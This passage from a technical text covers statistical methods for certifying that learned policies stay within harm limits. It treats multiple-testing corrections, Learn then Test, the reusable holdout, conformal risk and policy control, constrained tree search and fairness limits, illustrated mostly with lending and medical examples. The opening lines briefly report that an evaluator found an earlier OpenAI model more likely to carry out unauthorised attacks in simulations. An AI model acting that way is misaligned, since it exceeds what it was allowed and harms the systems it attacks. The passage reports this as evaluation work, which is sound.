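A limit set relative to the previous model can allow the faults that model already had. OpenAI had classified the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, as "critical" for cybersecurity, and the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

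Checking that a model meets an absolute limit of one violation in 1,000 tasks would take about 3,000 test tasks without a violation, as with rare harmful answers. Each retrained model would need a fresh set of test tasks.

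## Choosing among many policies with the same held-out data

Each time a developer tests another policy on the same held-out tasks, an unsafe policy gets another chance to pass by luck. A developer whose model has just failed will still want to reuse the tasks for the next version, because new ones are expensive. Several methods correct for repeated testing, and some need far more data than others.

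### The price of another attempt

One version of the 2015 policy improvement method searches and tests in rounds, adding each policy that passes to a list. The original paper stated that the chance of ever accepting a policy below the performance floor over k rounds is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ after a reader, Dohyun P. Kim, pointed out the mistake. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound is 50% for ten rounds and reaches 100% at twenty, where it no longer guarantees anything.

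The corrected bound comes from Boole's inequality, which adds the error probabilities of the rounds. If the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one error in ten rounds would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Thomas leaves open whether this lower figure holds for his algorithm, whose rounds share training data. The error rate in the mountain car experiments was under 0.6%, far below both figures, but a user cannot count on such a low rate in another task.

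Using new data in every round does not remove this problem. Radi and colleagues drew new episodes in each of up to ten rounds to avoid multiple comparisons, and stopped as soon as the learned policy's lower bound exceeded the old policy's return. New episodes prevent the search from overfitting to earlier test data, but the program still gets up to ten attempts. If every candidate were slightly worse than the old policy and had a 5% chance of passing, about 40% of runs would end with an unsafe policy.

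A lender that plans at most ten attempts can run each test with δ = 0.005. If it doesn't want to set a maximum, it can start with δ = 0.025 and halve it for each new attempt, so that the total never exceeds 0.05. By the tenth attempt, δ is about 0.00005.

These corrections work on a single held-out set only if the lender stops at the first policy that passes and, until then, learns only that each candidate failed. The list of candidates is then effectively fixed before the first test, because each proposal depends only on how many earlier ones failed. A lender who also sees the measured rates can adjust the next policy to fit those particular records, so the correction must cover every policy the search might have proposed in response.

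### Covering a whole class at once

A uniform bound holds for all the policies in a class simultaneously, so the lender may choose among them in any way it likes. With N policies, each gets an error probability of δ/N, and Hoeffding's margin for m cases becomes

√(ln(N/δ) / (2m)).

The table uses 1,000 held-out applicants and δ = 0.05. The last column applies the same division of δ to the exact binomial test.

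| Policies covered | Hoeffding margin | Highest observed rate that passes an exact test of a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 8.4% |
| 20 | 0.055 | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 6.4% |
| 1 million | 0.092 | 5.2% |
| 1 trillion | 0.124 | 3.7% |

The margin grows slowly with N, because N appears inside a logarithm, but even a simple class can contain a very large number of policies. There are about a trillion linear rules with ten weights if each weight can take only 16 values. Hoeffding's margin for that many policies exceeds 0.10, so even a policy that wrongly refused nobody in the sample would fail a 10% limit. The lender would need about 10,200 applicants to bring the margin back to 0.039.

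For short lists, however, a uniform bound can be better than splitting the data. If the lender tests 20 policies on all 1,000 records, the Hoeffding margin is 0.055, the same as for one policy on 500 records. A lender with fewer than 20 policies therefore gets a narrower margin by testing them all on all the data than by holding out half. The insulin program used the same approach for its 27 ranges of settings.

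For larger classes, Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a carefully optimised uniform bound, but it performed poorly in practice. They had expected this, because ensuring that a bound holds for every policy, including the bad ones, is harder than finding the one safe policy the lender needs.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos and colleagues' own method, Learn then Test, starts from a model that someone has already trained and adjusts a few settings, such as the cut-off above which the lender grants a loan. It has four steps:

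1. List the possible settings.
2. For each setting, compute a p-value on the held-out data. This is an upper limit on the chance of seeing such low harm if the true harm were above the limit.
3. Apply a multiple-testing rule that accepts some of the settings and has at most a δ chance of accepting any unsafe one.
4. Use any accepted setting, or none if the list is empty.

In step 4 the lender can pick the accepted setting with the highest profit on the same held-out data. With probability 1 − δ every setting on the accepted list is safe, so this choice doesn't bring back selection bias.

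Step 3 needs a stricter rule than testing each setting at δ. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, N independent tests of unsafe settings produce at least one false acceptance with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ, which is 64% for 20 tests at δ = 0.05. The Bonferroni correction accepts a setting only if its p-value is at most δ/N. This always keeps the probability of any false acceptance at or below δ, but it is stricter than necessary when neighbouring settings behave alike, because their errors then tend to coincide.

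Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the settings. The lender orders the settings before looking at the held-out data, tests them one by one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. An error can occur only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes, which has probability at most δ.

Suppose the lender has 20 levels of strictness and tests them from the most lenient to the strictest on 1,000 applicants. Level 8 wrongly refuses 70 of them, level 9 refuses 80 and level 10 refuses 91. At δ = 0.05 the exact test allows up to 84 wrongful refusals, so levels 1 to 9 pass, level 10 fails and the lender adopts level 9. With the Bonferroni correction the test would allow only 73, and the lender would adopt level 8.

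*Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) applies the procedure to recommendation lists. The program starts with lists short enough to be certain to meet the limit on unsuitable items, then lengthens them until the p-value exceeds δ.

The guarantee holds for any order, but a bad order can make the method useless. If the lender put a policy with 12% wrongful refusals first, the program would almost always stop there and return nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several places in the order and giving each start an equal share of δ. A more general version gives every setting its own share and, when a setting passes, transfers that share to its neighbours.

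They tried this version on an image classifier with two settings. One determined when the classifier should flag an image as unlike its training data, and the other how many labels it should offer for the remaining images. There were about a million pairs of settings and 8,000 held-out images. With δ = 10%, the selected pair broke a limit in 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data, which matches the permitted error rate. Bonferroni's error rate is typically far below the permitted one because it selects needlessly cautious settings.

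### The reusable holdout

Fixed-sequence testing doesn't help an analyst who thinks of the next policy only after seeing how the last one did. In 2015 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout for this situation. The analyst never sees the held-out data and can only send questions to a program, such as "What is this policy's rate of wrongful refusals?" For each question, the program does the following:

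1. It computes the answer on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training answer.
3. Otherwise it returns the held-out answer with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget of such answers.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 2 percentage points. If a policy has a rate of 8.0% on the training data and 8.6% on the held-out data, the program returns 8.0%, and the analyst learns only that the two rates are close. Suppose the analyst then overfits, and the next policy has a rate of 6.0% on the training data but 9.5% on the held-out data. The program adds noise to the held-out rate and returns, say, 9.8%. The noise hides the influence of any single applicant, so the analyst cannot tune later policies to the peculiarities of the held-out records.

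The number of held-out records that the proof requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the budget for disagreements. An analyst who rarely overfits can therefore ask a great many questions, but the answers are less precise than those of a single test. If the answer is 8.0%, the true rate could be a few points higher, so a lender with a 10% limit would have to allow for the threshold and the noise as well as ordinary sampling error. With 1,000 applicants, the lender would do better to keep the records for one final test.

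### Conformal risk control

If the lender only wants to adjust one setting of a finished policy, it can use the held-out data to choose the setting directly. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) presents a method for this. Let λ be the setting, with higher values more cautious, and let each of n held-out records have a harm between 0 and B. The program chooses the lowest λ for which

(total harm on the held-out records + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

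where α is the limit. The expected harm to the next person is then at most α.

For the lender, λ is leniency and each wrongful refusal counts as a harm of 1. With 1,000 applicants and a limit of 10%, the program can allow up to 99 wrongful refusals, because (99 + 1)/1,001 is just under 0.10.

The proof starts from a hypothetical dataset that includes the next applicant's record. The next applicant is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 records, so if the program could choose λ to keep their average harm at or below α, the next applicant's expected harm would also be at most α. That applicant's actual harm is unknown, so the program uses the maximum, B, which can only make the choice of λ more cautious. If extra caution never increases the harm to anyone, the expected harm is still at most α.

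That last condition, monotonicity, holds for wrongful refusals, since a more lenient cut-off never refuses someone whom a stricter one accepted. Other harms can both rise and fall as the cut-off gets stricter. Suppose a program deletes doubtful claims from a medical answer, and the answer contains a false claim with a confidence of 0.9 and two true ones with 0.8 and 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.6, the program keeps all three claims, and one third of them are false. With a cut-off of 0.85, it keeps only the false claim, so all of the remaining answer is false.

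Without monotonicity the guarantee can fail completely. *Conformal Risk Control* constructs a case in which the expected harm comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the limit. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) analyses this case in more detail. Every setting except the most cautious one has the same true risk p, which is above α. With enough settings, one of them will look acceptable by luck, and the method selects it. The limit holds if n is large compared with

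ln(number of settings) / (p − α)².

For a true risk of 12%, a limit of 10% and 1,000 settings, this comes to about 17,000 records, ignoring an unspecified constant factor. The failure is the same selection bias that makes a search on the test data unreliable, and monotonicity normally prevents it.

One remedy is to replace each person's harm at a given setting with the worst harm they would suffer at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can greatly overstate the harm. Suppose higher-numbered settings are more cautious, and one person is harmed only at setting 5 and another only at setting 6. No setting harms both people, but the method counts both as harmed at settings 1 to 5.

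*Conformal Policy Control* instead applies the worst-case rule to the average, starting at the safest setting and moving towards less cautious ones until the adjusted average first exceeds α. The expected harm is then at most α + Kε, where K is the most that anyone's harm can change per unit of λ, and ε measures how much the chosen λ moves when one record changes. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) also relies on stability instead of monotonicity, and shows that monotonicity ensured stability in the original method.

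### Capping how far a policy may move

*Conformal Policy Control* extends the idea to settings that change the policy itself. It needs a safe policy π₀, whose expected harm is already at most α, and an optimised policy π, which may come from any training method. The program limits the ratio of their probabilities, the same ratio that importance sampling uses as a weight. With a cap of β, the new policy's probability for each action a is proportional to

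min(π(a|x), β × π₀(a|x)).

A very low cap gives back the safe policy, and a very high one gives the optimised policy.

In the earlier example of credit limits, suppose the safe policy raises a customer's limit with probability 0.1, leaves it unchanged with probability 0.7 and cuts it with probability 0.2. The optimised policy uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a cap of 2, the probability of a raise falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the other two stay the same. The three probabilities then add to 0.6, so the program divides each by 0.6 and gets 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17.

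The program chooses the cap using only records from the safe policy. Suppose there are 1,000 records, 100 of them raises, and the only arrears followed 20 of those raises. The program tries caps from lowest to highest. For each cap, it reweights the records, adds one imaginary record with the largest weight and the maximum harm, and computes the average harm. It stops when the average exceeds α, here 7%.

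| Cap β | Chance of a raise | Weight on each recorded raise | Estimated arrears, with the imaginary record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% | 1.0 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.0 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 33% | 3.3 | 6.98% |
| 3 | 43% | 4.3 | 9.0% |
| 6 | 60% | 6.0 | 12.5% |

The highest cap in the table that the lender may use is 2. The optimised policy on its own would cause arrears in about 12% of cases, so it would fail any reasonable test of a 7% limit.

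The deployed program applies the cap by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β × π₀/π). If it rejects the action, it draws again. Here it accepts a third of the proposed raises and all other actions, so it needs 1.67 draws per decision on average. Rejection sampling is useful for language models because the program doesn't have to list all possible responses. When the cap is low, drawing from the safe policy instead takes less computation.

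The formal guarantee is weaker than a flat limit of α. The theorem bounds the expected harm by

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one record changes. If that change were 1%, the lender's bound would be 7.9% instead of 7%. The theorem also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute when the records come from several earlier policies. The experiments use an approximation that treats all those policies as one mixture, and they estimate the largest weight from a sample.

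### The three experiments

| Task | Harm | Data | Limit α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering medical answers | Share of remaining claims that are false | About 4,850 questions, 25 random splits | 20 values from 0.5% to 10% |
| Choosing records to label | Choosing an infeasible record | Three data sets with 1,503, 8,192 and 33,005 records | 20% |
| Designing sequences | Producing an infeasible sequence | Sequences of 32 symbols, 20 rounds of training | Several values |

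In the medical task, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o divided them into claims, and the program chose among 200 confidence thresholds for deleting claims. For each of the 20 limits, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the limit. The method kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test and the method based on each person's worst harm, and often many more. Learn then Test would be expected to keep fewer because it gives a stronger guarantee. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labelled which claims were false by comparing them with reference answers, so the experiment measures agreement with that model's labels. The program only tunes a filter and doesn't change a policy, so this task tests the generalised form of conformal risk control, not the cap.

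The second task does test the cap. A program chose which records to label next in order to train a regression model, and preferred records about which the model was uncertain. The researchers made unusual records more likely to be infeasible, so this preference led the program towards them. The program started with 48 records, about ten of which were used to set the cap, and added ten more one at a time. It kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% limit while the model's error fell. On some data sets the error was lower than without the cap. This may be partly because the researchers gave infeasible records noisier labels, so avoiding them improved the training data.

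For the third task, they trained a small language model with 14 million parameters to propose sequences that imitate the structure of protein design problems. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The cap kept this rate under control, and with caps above 60% the search found slightly better sequences than without one, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. A cap of 60% makes sense here because an infeasible sequence wastes only one evaluation, but it would be absurd for arrears or harmful answers.

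Another experiment compared the cap with an ordinary method for constrained search at three levels of randomness. At all three levels, the capped version stayed well below the 40% limit, while the ordinary method exceeded it.

### An average limit or a high-probability limit

Conformal methods limit the expected harm averaged over all the data sets the user might have drawn, whereas a safety test limits the chance that the returned policy's expected harm exceeds α. For the lender's cut-off, with 1,000 applicants and a limit of 10%, conformal risk control allows 99 wrongful refusals and the exact safety test allows 84. If many lenders used conformal risk control with a finely adjustable cut-off, about 48% of them would get a rule whose true rate was above 10%. Most of these rules would exceed the limit only slightly, and the other lenders' lower rates would keep the average within it.

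Neither guarantee implies the other. If the expected rate is at most 10%, the true rate could be 20% or more in up to half of all runs. A policy that stays within 10% in 95% of runs could harm everyone in the other 5% of runs, making the average rate as high as 14.5%. *Conformal Policy Control* presents the two guarantees as different trade-offs.

An average limit suits a company that sets cut-offs for hundreds of similar products and cares about total harm. A hospital that adopts one dosing policy will use it on all its patients, and those patients gain nothing if other hospitals' policies are safer than required. For a single decision like this, the high-probability limit is closer to what the user wants. Its drawback in the lender's example is 15 wrongful refusals per 1,000 applicants.

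### Adjusting somebody else's policy

The usual safety test can reject a third party's policy but, as with GC-PG, cannot adjust it. *Conformal Policy Control* presents the ability to adjust such a policy as its greatest difference from Seldonian algorithms.

The Seldonian guarantee can cover any procedure that turns data into a policy, including one that adjusts an existing policy. The lender could take the optimised credit policy, list caps from 0.4 upwards in steps of 0.1, and run fixed-sequence tests at δ = 0.05 on the importance-weighted records. With the t bound and a 7% limit on arrears, every cap up to 1.3 passes and 1.4 fails. The lender would raise credit limits for 25% of customers, compared with 33% under the conformal method, with an approximate 95% guarantee on the true rate of arrears. Learn then Test already tests the settings of any trained model this way, and the 2015 work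 on policy improvement mixed new policies with old ones for a similar reason.

Unlike a safety test, the conformal method also needs a policy that already meets the limit. If the lender's existing rule wrongly refuses 15% of applicants, it cannot serve as the safe policy for a 10% limit. The lender could still find a better rule by searching and testing, if the records were good enough.

Both ways of capping a policy require its action probabilities. A company that accesses a language model through an interface that returns only text cannot apply either cap, because it cannot compute the ratio of the model's probabilities to a safe model's. It can still test the model's responses on held-out prompts, or filter them with a separate score and tune the threshold.

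## How exhaustive and constrained search fare as tasks grow

The number of policies grows very quickly with the size of a task. The gridworld in the 2015 experiments on policy improvement has 16 cells with four possible moves in each, so it has 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, deterministic policies, which always make the same move in a given cell. A computer that checked a million of them per second would finish in 72 minutes. Ni and Kamgarpour's 7×7 gridworld has about 3 × 10²⁹ deterministic policies, and the same computer would need about 10¹⁶ years.

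When there is no constraint, a program can find the best policy without checking them all. Dynamic programming computes the value of each cell and picks the move with the best expected outcome, one cell at a time. A limit on total harm links the choices across cells, because whether the agent can take a risky shortcut in one corner depends on the risks it takes elsewhere. If the policy may choose moves at random and the program knows how the grid responds to each move, linear programming still solves the problem quickly. The 7×7 grid needs only 196 variables, one for each pair of cell and move. But if the policy must be deterministic, the problem is NP-hard, as the mathematician Eugene Feinberg showed in 2000. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

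The lender faces the same difficulty with decision trees. A tree sorts applicants through a series of yes/no questions, such as whether their debts are below £20,000, and assigns an action to each final branch, or leaf. With 1,000 applicants and ten numerical features, there are about 10,000 places to split the data.

| Levels of splits | Splits in the tree | Possible trees, before choosing actions | Ways to assign "grant" or "refuse" |
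|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁴ | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 10¹² | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 10²⁸ | 256 |

### Exact search over trees

*Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (Zhou, Athey and Wager, 2018) describes a program that finds the best tree without checking every possible tree. It first uses a doubly robust method to estimate the score of every action for every applicant. It then tries each possible first split, which divides the applicants into two branches. The total score is the sum of the two branches' scores, so the program can find the best subtree for each branch separately. For a two-level tree, it compares about 10,000 × 2 × 10,000 = 200 million options instead of 10¹².

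With 1,000 records, ten features, three actions and two levels of splits, the search took less than a second on a laptop. According to the paper's formula, each further level multiplies the worst-case time by twice the number of records times the number of features, here 20,000. If two levels take one second, three take about five and a half hours and four take nearly 13 years. Ten yes/no features give only ten places to split, so each level multiplies the time by 20. *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees* (2025) also reports that an earlier exact method scales poorly beyond shallow trees and small data sets.

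Greedy search takes less computation than a full search because it picks each split as if it were the last. Another shortcut is to keep the full search but consider only every tenth split point. Zhou and colleagues compared these methods in a simulation with three actions, averaging over 400 runs. The table shows how much reward each method lost relative to the best two-level tree. Choosing actions at random lost 0.868.

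| Records | Exact search | Every tenth split | Greedy search | Exact search, importance sampling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.128 | 0.127 | 0.492 | 0.212 |
| 2,500 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.194 | 0.215 |

Skipping split points barely worsened the results. Greedy search did much worse because it split on the wrong feature first, even with 10,000 noise-free records. The best first split was useful only in combination with the splits below it. Exact search cannot make up for poor estimates, as the last column shows. It found the tree with the highest estimated reward, but the estimates relied on a model of the old policy's probabilities, and more data did not reduce the loss.

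Deeper trees also need more data. Athey and Wager bound the loss from using a learned policy by a quantity proportional to √(V/n), where V measures the complexity of the policy class and n is the number of records. Zhou and colleagues' bound for trees scales similarly. Adding a level roughly doubles the number of splits, so the lender needs about twice as many records to keep the same bound.

### Trees as integer programs

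Zhou and colleagues also wrote the search as an integer program, a standard form of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In their version, some variables choose the feature and threshold for each split, others record which leaf each applicant reaches, and the rest give each leaf an action. The number of variables is

splits × (features + 1) + leaves × (records + actions).

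With 500 records, ten features, three actions and two levels of splits, the problem has 3 × 11 + 4 × 503 = 2,045 variables. A third level raises this to 4,101. Each added level roughly doubles the number of variables, and the worst-case solution time grows exponentially with that number. The 2,045-variable problem took three hours to solve on a laptop, while tree search on the same laptop solved a problem with twice as many records in under a second.

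The advantage of an integer program is that the user can add constraints to it. The faster tree search solves each branch separately, which it can't do when a limit applies to the whole population. Suppose the lender's first split separates low from high incomes, and each branch has two possible subtrees. The overall grant rates of groups A and B may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The last column shows how much each subtree adds to A's lead over B in overall grant rate.

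| Branch | Subtree | Profit | Addition to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | L1 | £50,000 | +15 points |
| Low income | L2 | £40,000 | +5 points |
| High income | H1 | £50,000 | +5 points |
| High income | H2 | £45,000 | −10 points |

Searching each branch separately selects L1 and H1, which earn £100,000 but have a gap of 20 points. Applying the 10-point limit within each branch rules out L1 and leaves L2 and H1, which earn £90,000. The best permitted tree combines L1 with H2, earning £95,000 with a gap of 5 points. Whether L1 is acceptable depends on the choice in the other branch, so a program that keeps only one subtree per branch can discard a subtree that belongs to the best permitted tree.

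The program could keep every subtree that offers a different trade-off between profit and fairness, but the list may grow very quickly with more levels and groups. It could also use Lagrangian search, which subtracts a penalty from profit for each point of A's lead. With any penalty between about £333 and £1,000 per point, L1 and H2 are the best choices in their own branches, so separate searches find the right tree, but a penalty that works this way does not always exist.

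### Budget and fairness limits in practice

*Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2021) uses an integer program to impose several kinds of limit on a tree. The user can cap the share of people who get a scarce treatment, or require that groups receive it at similar rates, either overall or among people with the same level of need. The user can also set a minimum average outcome for each group. The paper reduces the size of the program by combining people with identical features into a single case.

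They tested the method on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies greatly between patients. The tree assigned a low, medium or high dose based on 3,000 training patients, and they evaluated it on 1,386 others. A published formula supplied each patient's correct dose, so they could check any policy. These are the times without budget or fairness limits:

| Method | Levels of splits | Time |
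|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' tree search | 2 | Under 10 seconds |
| Integer program | 2 | About 100 seconds |
| Integer program | 3 or 4 | Unsolved after 4 hours |

The unsolved programs still produced useful trees, although none had been proved optimal. When time ran out, the solver had found a tree and proved that no other could score more than about 20% higher on the training data. On average, these trees gave the correct dose to 86.0% (three levels) and 87.3% (four levels) of new patients, compared with about 84.5% for the two-level trees when the recorded doses were random and a little under 80% when they were not.

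Exact search can also overfit. In one of the settings with non-random doses, the faster tree search could split age, height and weight at any value, and its trees assigned the correct dose to 73% of new patients. The integer program used five bands for each of these features and reached 76%. The two methods had performed about equally well on the training patients.

Jo and colleagues tested a budget limit on simulated data in which about half the population needed the treatment. When the tree could treat only 5% of the population, the share of people who got the right decision fell from as much as 78% to 57%. The budget caused this loss, so a better search could not avoid it.

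They tested a fairness limit on the warfarin data, where the unrestricted trees gave White patients the correct dose less often than other patients. The median gap was 4 points when the recorded doses were random and 8 points when they were not. They set limits of 1 to 8 points on the estimated gap, and tighter limits generally reduced the true gap. With random doses, however, trees that met the 1-point limit on the estimated gap had a median gap of about 2 points in the other direction on new patients.

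Such a tight limit would have been difficult to confirm on held-out data. If half of the 1,386 test patients were White and 80% of each half got the correct dose, the 95% margin on the gap would be about 3.5 points, so even a tree with no gap would fail. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 17,000 patients, but fewer than 5,000 were available for training and testing combined.

*Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) builds the integer program from complete paths instead of individual splits, such as "if income is above £30,000 and there are no missed payments, grant". The program calculates each path's total estimated reward in advance, then selects up to a set number of paths that together form a valid tree. Users can add their own constraints. The number of candidate paths can still become very large. With ten yes/no features, a path can require "yes", require "no"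 or ignore each feature, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. With 20 features, there are about 3.5 billion.

### Adjusting the features first

Another way to keep tree search fast is to remove information about sensitive attributes before the search begins. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) replace each feature value with the person's rank within their own group. A Swiss woman who earned more than 70% of Swiss women then has the same earnings value as a foreign man who earned more than 70% of foreign men. The program can search for the best tree as usual, because the fairness requirement no longer makes the choice in one branch depend on the others.

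Afterwards, it converts the ranks in the tree back into ordinary values. A split at the 33rd percentile may correspond to different earnings for men and women, so the final rule is readable but sets different thresholds for different groups. It may be illegal for a lender to use such a rule.

Bearth and colleagues used data on 64,262 unemployed people in Switzerland to choose between job programmes, such as computer and vocational courses. The trees used age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree. The table shows the estimated average months in work over the following 31 months, and Cramér's V, which measures the association between the assigned programme and a person's gender and nationality on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

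| Policy | Months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Best programme for each person, no tree | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Tree that may use gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree without gender and nationality | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree with adjusted features | 17.88 | 0.087 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0.000 |

Leaving out gender and nationality reduced the association, but the adjustment reduced it much further with almost no loss in performance. However, the adjusted tree outperformed assigning everyone to a computer course by only about 0.01 months, or roughly eight hours. Since personalising the decision gained so little here, the experiment does not show that the loss from fairness would also be small where people need very different treatments.

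The adjustment also makes features independent of the sensitive attributes only individually, so combinations of adjusted features can still reveal a person's group. The association that remained in the test data was too large to be due to chance. The user cannot specify a gap, such as 5 points, so a lender with a numerical limit would still need a test.

### Limits no fast method can remove

Better software can solve larger integer programs, but some fairness problems are hard in principle. A program can quickly find a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss, a standard substitute for the number of errors. In 2017, Blake Woodworth and colleagues proved that if the classifier must also satisfy equalized odds, which requires equal error rates in both groups, even getting close to the best fair classifier can take exponential time. Their proof assumes that refuting random K-XOR formulas,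 a well-studied logic problem, is hard.

To get around this, they replaced the requirement of equal error rates with a looser constraint on the covariances between the classifier's output, the true outcome and group membership. With squared loss, this gives a convex problem that a computer can solve quickly. A classifier can satisfy the looser constraint and still have unequal error rates, so the lender would have to test those rates on held-out data.

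In 2018, Michael Kearns and colleagues studied fairness across many overlapping subgroups. Suppose a lender grants loans to all the men in group A and all the women in group B, and refuses everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, checking only the broad groups would show a 50% grant rate for men, women, A and B, and miss the 0% rate for women in A and men in B.

Auditing a classifier means checking whether any subgroup in a large class is treated unfairly. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. That task is believed to be hard in the worst case even for simple kinds of rule. The data requirement is more manageable. Ten yes/no attributes define 59,049 subgroups, and covering them all with Hoeffding's inequality takes roughly five times as many records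 as covering one, provided that the measure of unfairness gives less weight to small subgroups, as the one used by Kearns and colleagues does.

Their training method alternates between a learner, which chooses a classifier, and an auditor, which searches for the subgroup that the classifier treats worst. They proved that this works in a reasonable number of rounds if the learner and auditor can each solve their classification problems. In experiments, they used ordinary regression methods in place of exact solvers. These may work well on real data, since the hardness results concern the worst case, but an auditor that finds no violation may have missed one. A lender who cares about a few dozen subgroups can avoid this problem by naming them in advance and testing each one.

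### Local search with many parameters

Exact search is infeasible for large neural networks, so programs improve them through small changes. Black-box search could measure each parameter's effect on the result by changing one parameter at a time, which takes one evaluation per parameter. The smallest language model in the HC-RLHF experiments has about 1.5 billion parameters, so a single round would take about 48 years at one evaluation per second. Gradient methods calculate all these effects together, using about as much computation as a few evaluations.

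CMA-ES tests parameters together, but the number of evaluations it needs to learn how they interact grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A lending rule with ten weights needs hundreds or a few thousand evaluations, so CMA-ES suits it. The reminder policy that Guo and colleagues studied has 19,000 parameters and would need hundreds of millions of evaluations or more.

More groups also mean more constraints. Ten groups form 45 pairs, each with a limit in both directions. Guo and colleagues correct only the pair with the largest gap at each step, which keeps the computation per update low. But correcting one pair can widen another pair's gap, so the program may have to correct the same pairs repeatedly.

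Gradient methods usually enforce the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, which can oscillate, as it did in the lending example. The multiplier peaks just as the policy becomes safe, which makes the policy more cautious than necessary. In 2020, Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel reduced these oscillations with a technique from control engineering. Their multiplier also responds to the current violation and to how fast harm is changing, so it can start to fall before the policy overshoots.

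The multiplier can also settle while the policy still breaks the limit. Guo and colleagues suggest capping their multipliers, which their convergence proof requires. In the opening example, the program chooses the strict policy, with 16% wrongful refusals, whenever the price of a wrongful refusal is below about £114. If the price were capped at £100, it would rise to the cap and stay there, and the program would keep choosing that policy. Even without a cap, a neural network can get stuck if every small change makes the penalised score worse, although a very different network would satisfy the constraint.

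### When no price gives the best policy

The dual problem is to find the penalty that gives the lowest upper bound on the score of any policy within the limit. The difference between this bound and the best permitted score is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, the lender loses nothing by searching over penalties.

Suppose the moderate lending policy earned £44 per applicant instead of £52, while the strict policy still earned £60 with 16% wrongful refusals and the lenient one £30 with 2%. The strict policy is then best at any price below about £214 per wrongful refusal, and the lenient policy is best above that. The moderate policy is not best at any price, although it is the best single policy within the 10% limit.

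A lender who could choose policies at random would do better. Using the strict policy for four in seven applicants and the lenient one for the rest gives exactly 10% wrongful refusals and a profit of about £47.14. That profit equals the bound from the dual problem, so the duality gap is £3.14 if the lender must use one of the three policies and zero if it may mix them.

The same reasoning applies to sequences of decisions. A program can mix any two policies by picking one at random at the start of each episode, and the mixture's average score and harm lie on the straight line between those of the two policies. In 2019, Santiago Paternain and colleagues proved that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap when the search covers all randomised policies and at least one of them stays strictly within the limits.

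A fixed neural network may be unable to represent such a mixture. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not usually produce a network that behaves like each of them half the time. Paternain and colleagues also showed that the duality gap is small if the network can closely approximate every policy. A program could avoid the gap by storing several networks and choosing among them at random, as the reductions approach does with classifiers. Even a zero duality gap does not help if the program fails to find the best policy for each penalty weight, and it usually cannot guarantee finding that policy with neural networks.

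### Benchmarks for constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, was an early attempt to keep neural networks close to meeting a safety limit throughout training. At each step, the method estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and harm. It then makes the change with the highest estimated reward among those that keep estimated harm within the limit and don't move the policy too far.

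Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far each update can exceed the limit, assuming the update solves the problem exactly. The bound contains the factor √(2κ) × γ / (1 − γ)², where κ is the permitted size of the change and γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this factor multiplies a measure of how much harm one step's change in behaviour can add by about 1,400. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee much on long tasks.

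In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei at OpenAI published Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Constrained policy optimisation had worked on simpler tasks, but errors in its approximations led it to exceed the limit on safety violations in nearly all of these environments. Ordinary policy-gradient methods with a Lagrange multiplier kept average violations close to the limit, but often earned much less reward than unconstrained training.

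### Failing to find and failing to certify

Results from 2025 and 2026 show that a constrained program can fail because its search finds no good policy or because there is too little evidence to approve one.

| Task | Did the search find a good candidate? | Could a test approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation robots (2026) | Yes, judged by average cost | Yes for the average, with new simulated episodes |
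| Blackjack for two (2025) | Not needed, since the operator supplied a list | Only from about 5,000 episodes |
| Drug-use data (2025) | RobinHood did not; GC-PG came close to the limit | No, because there were too few people |

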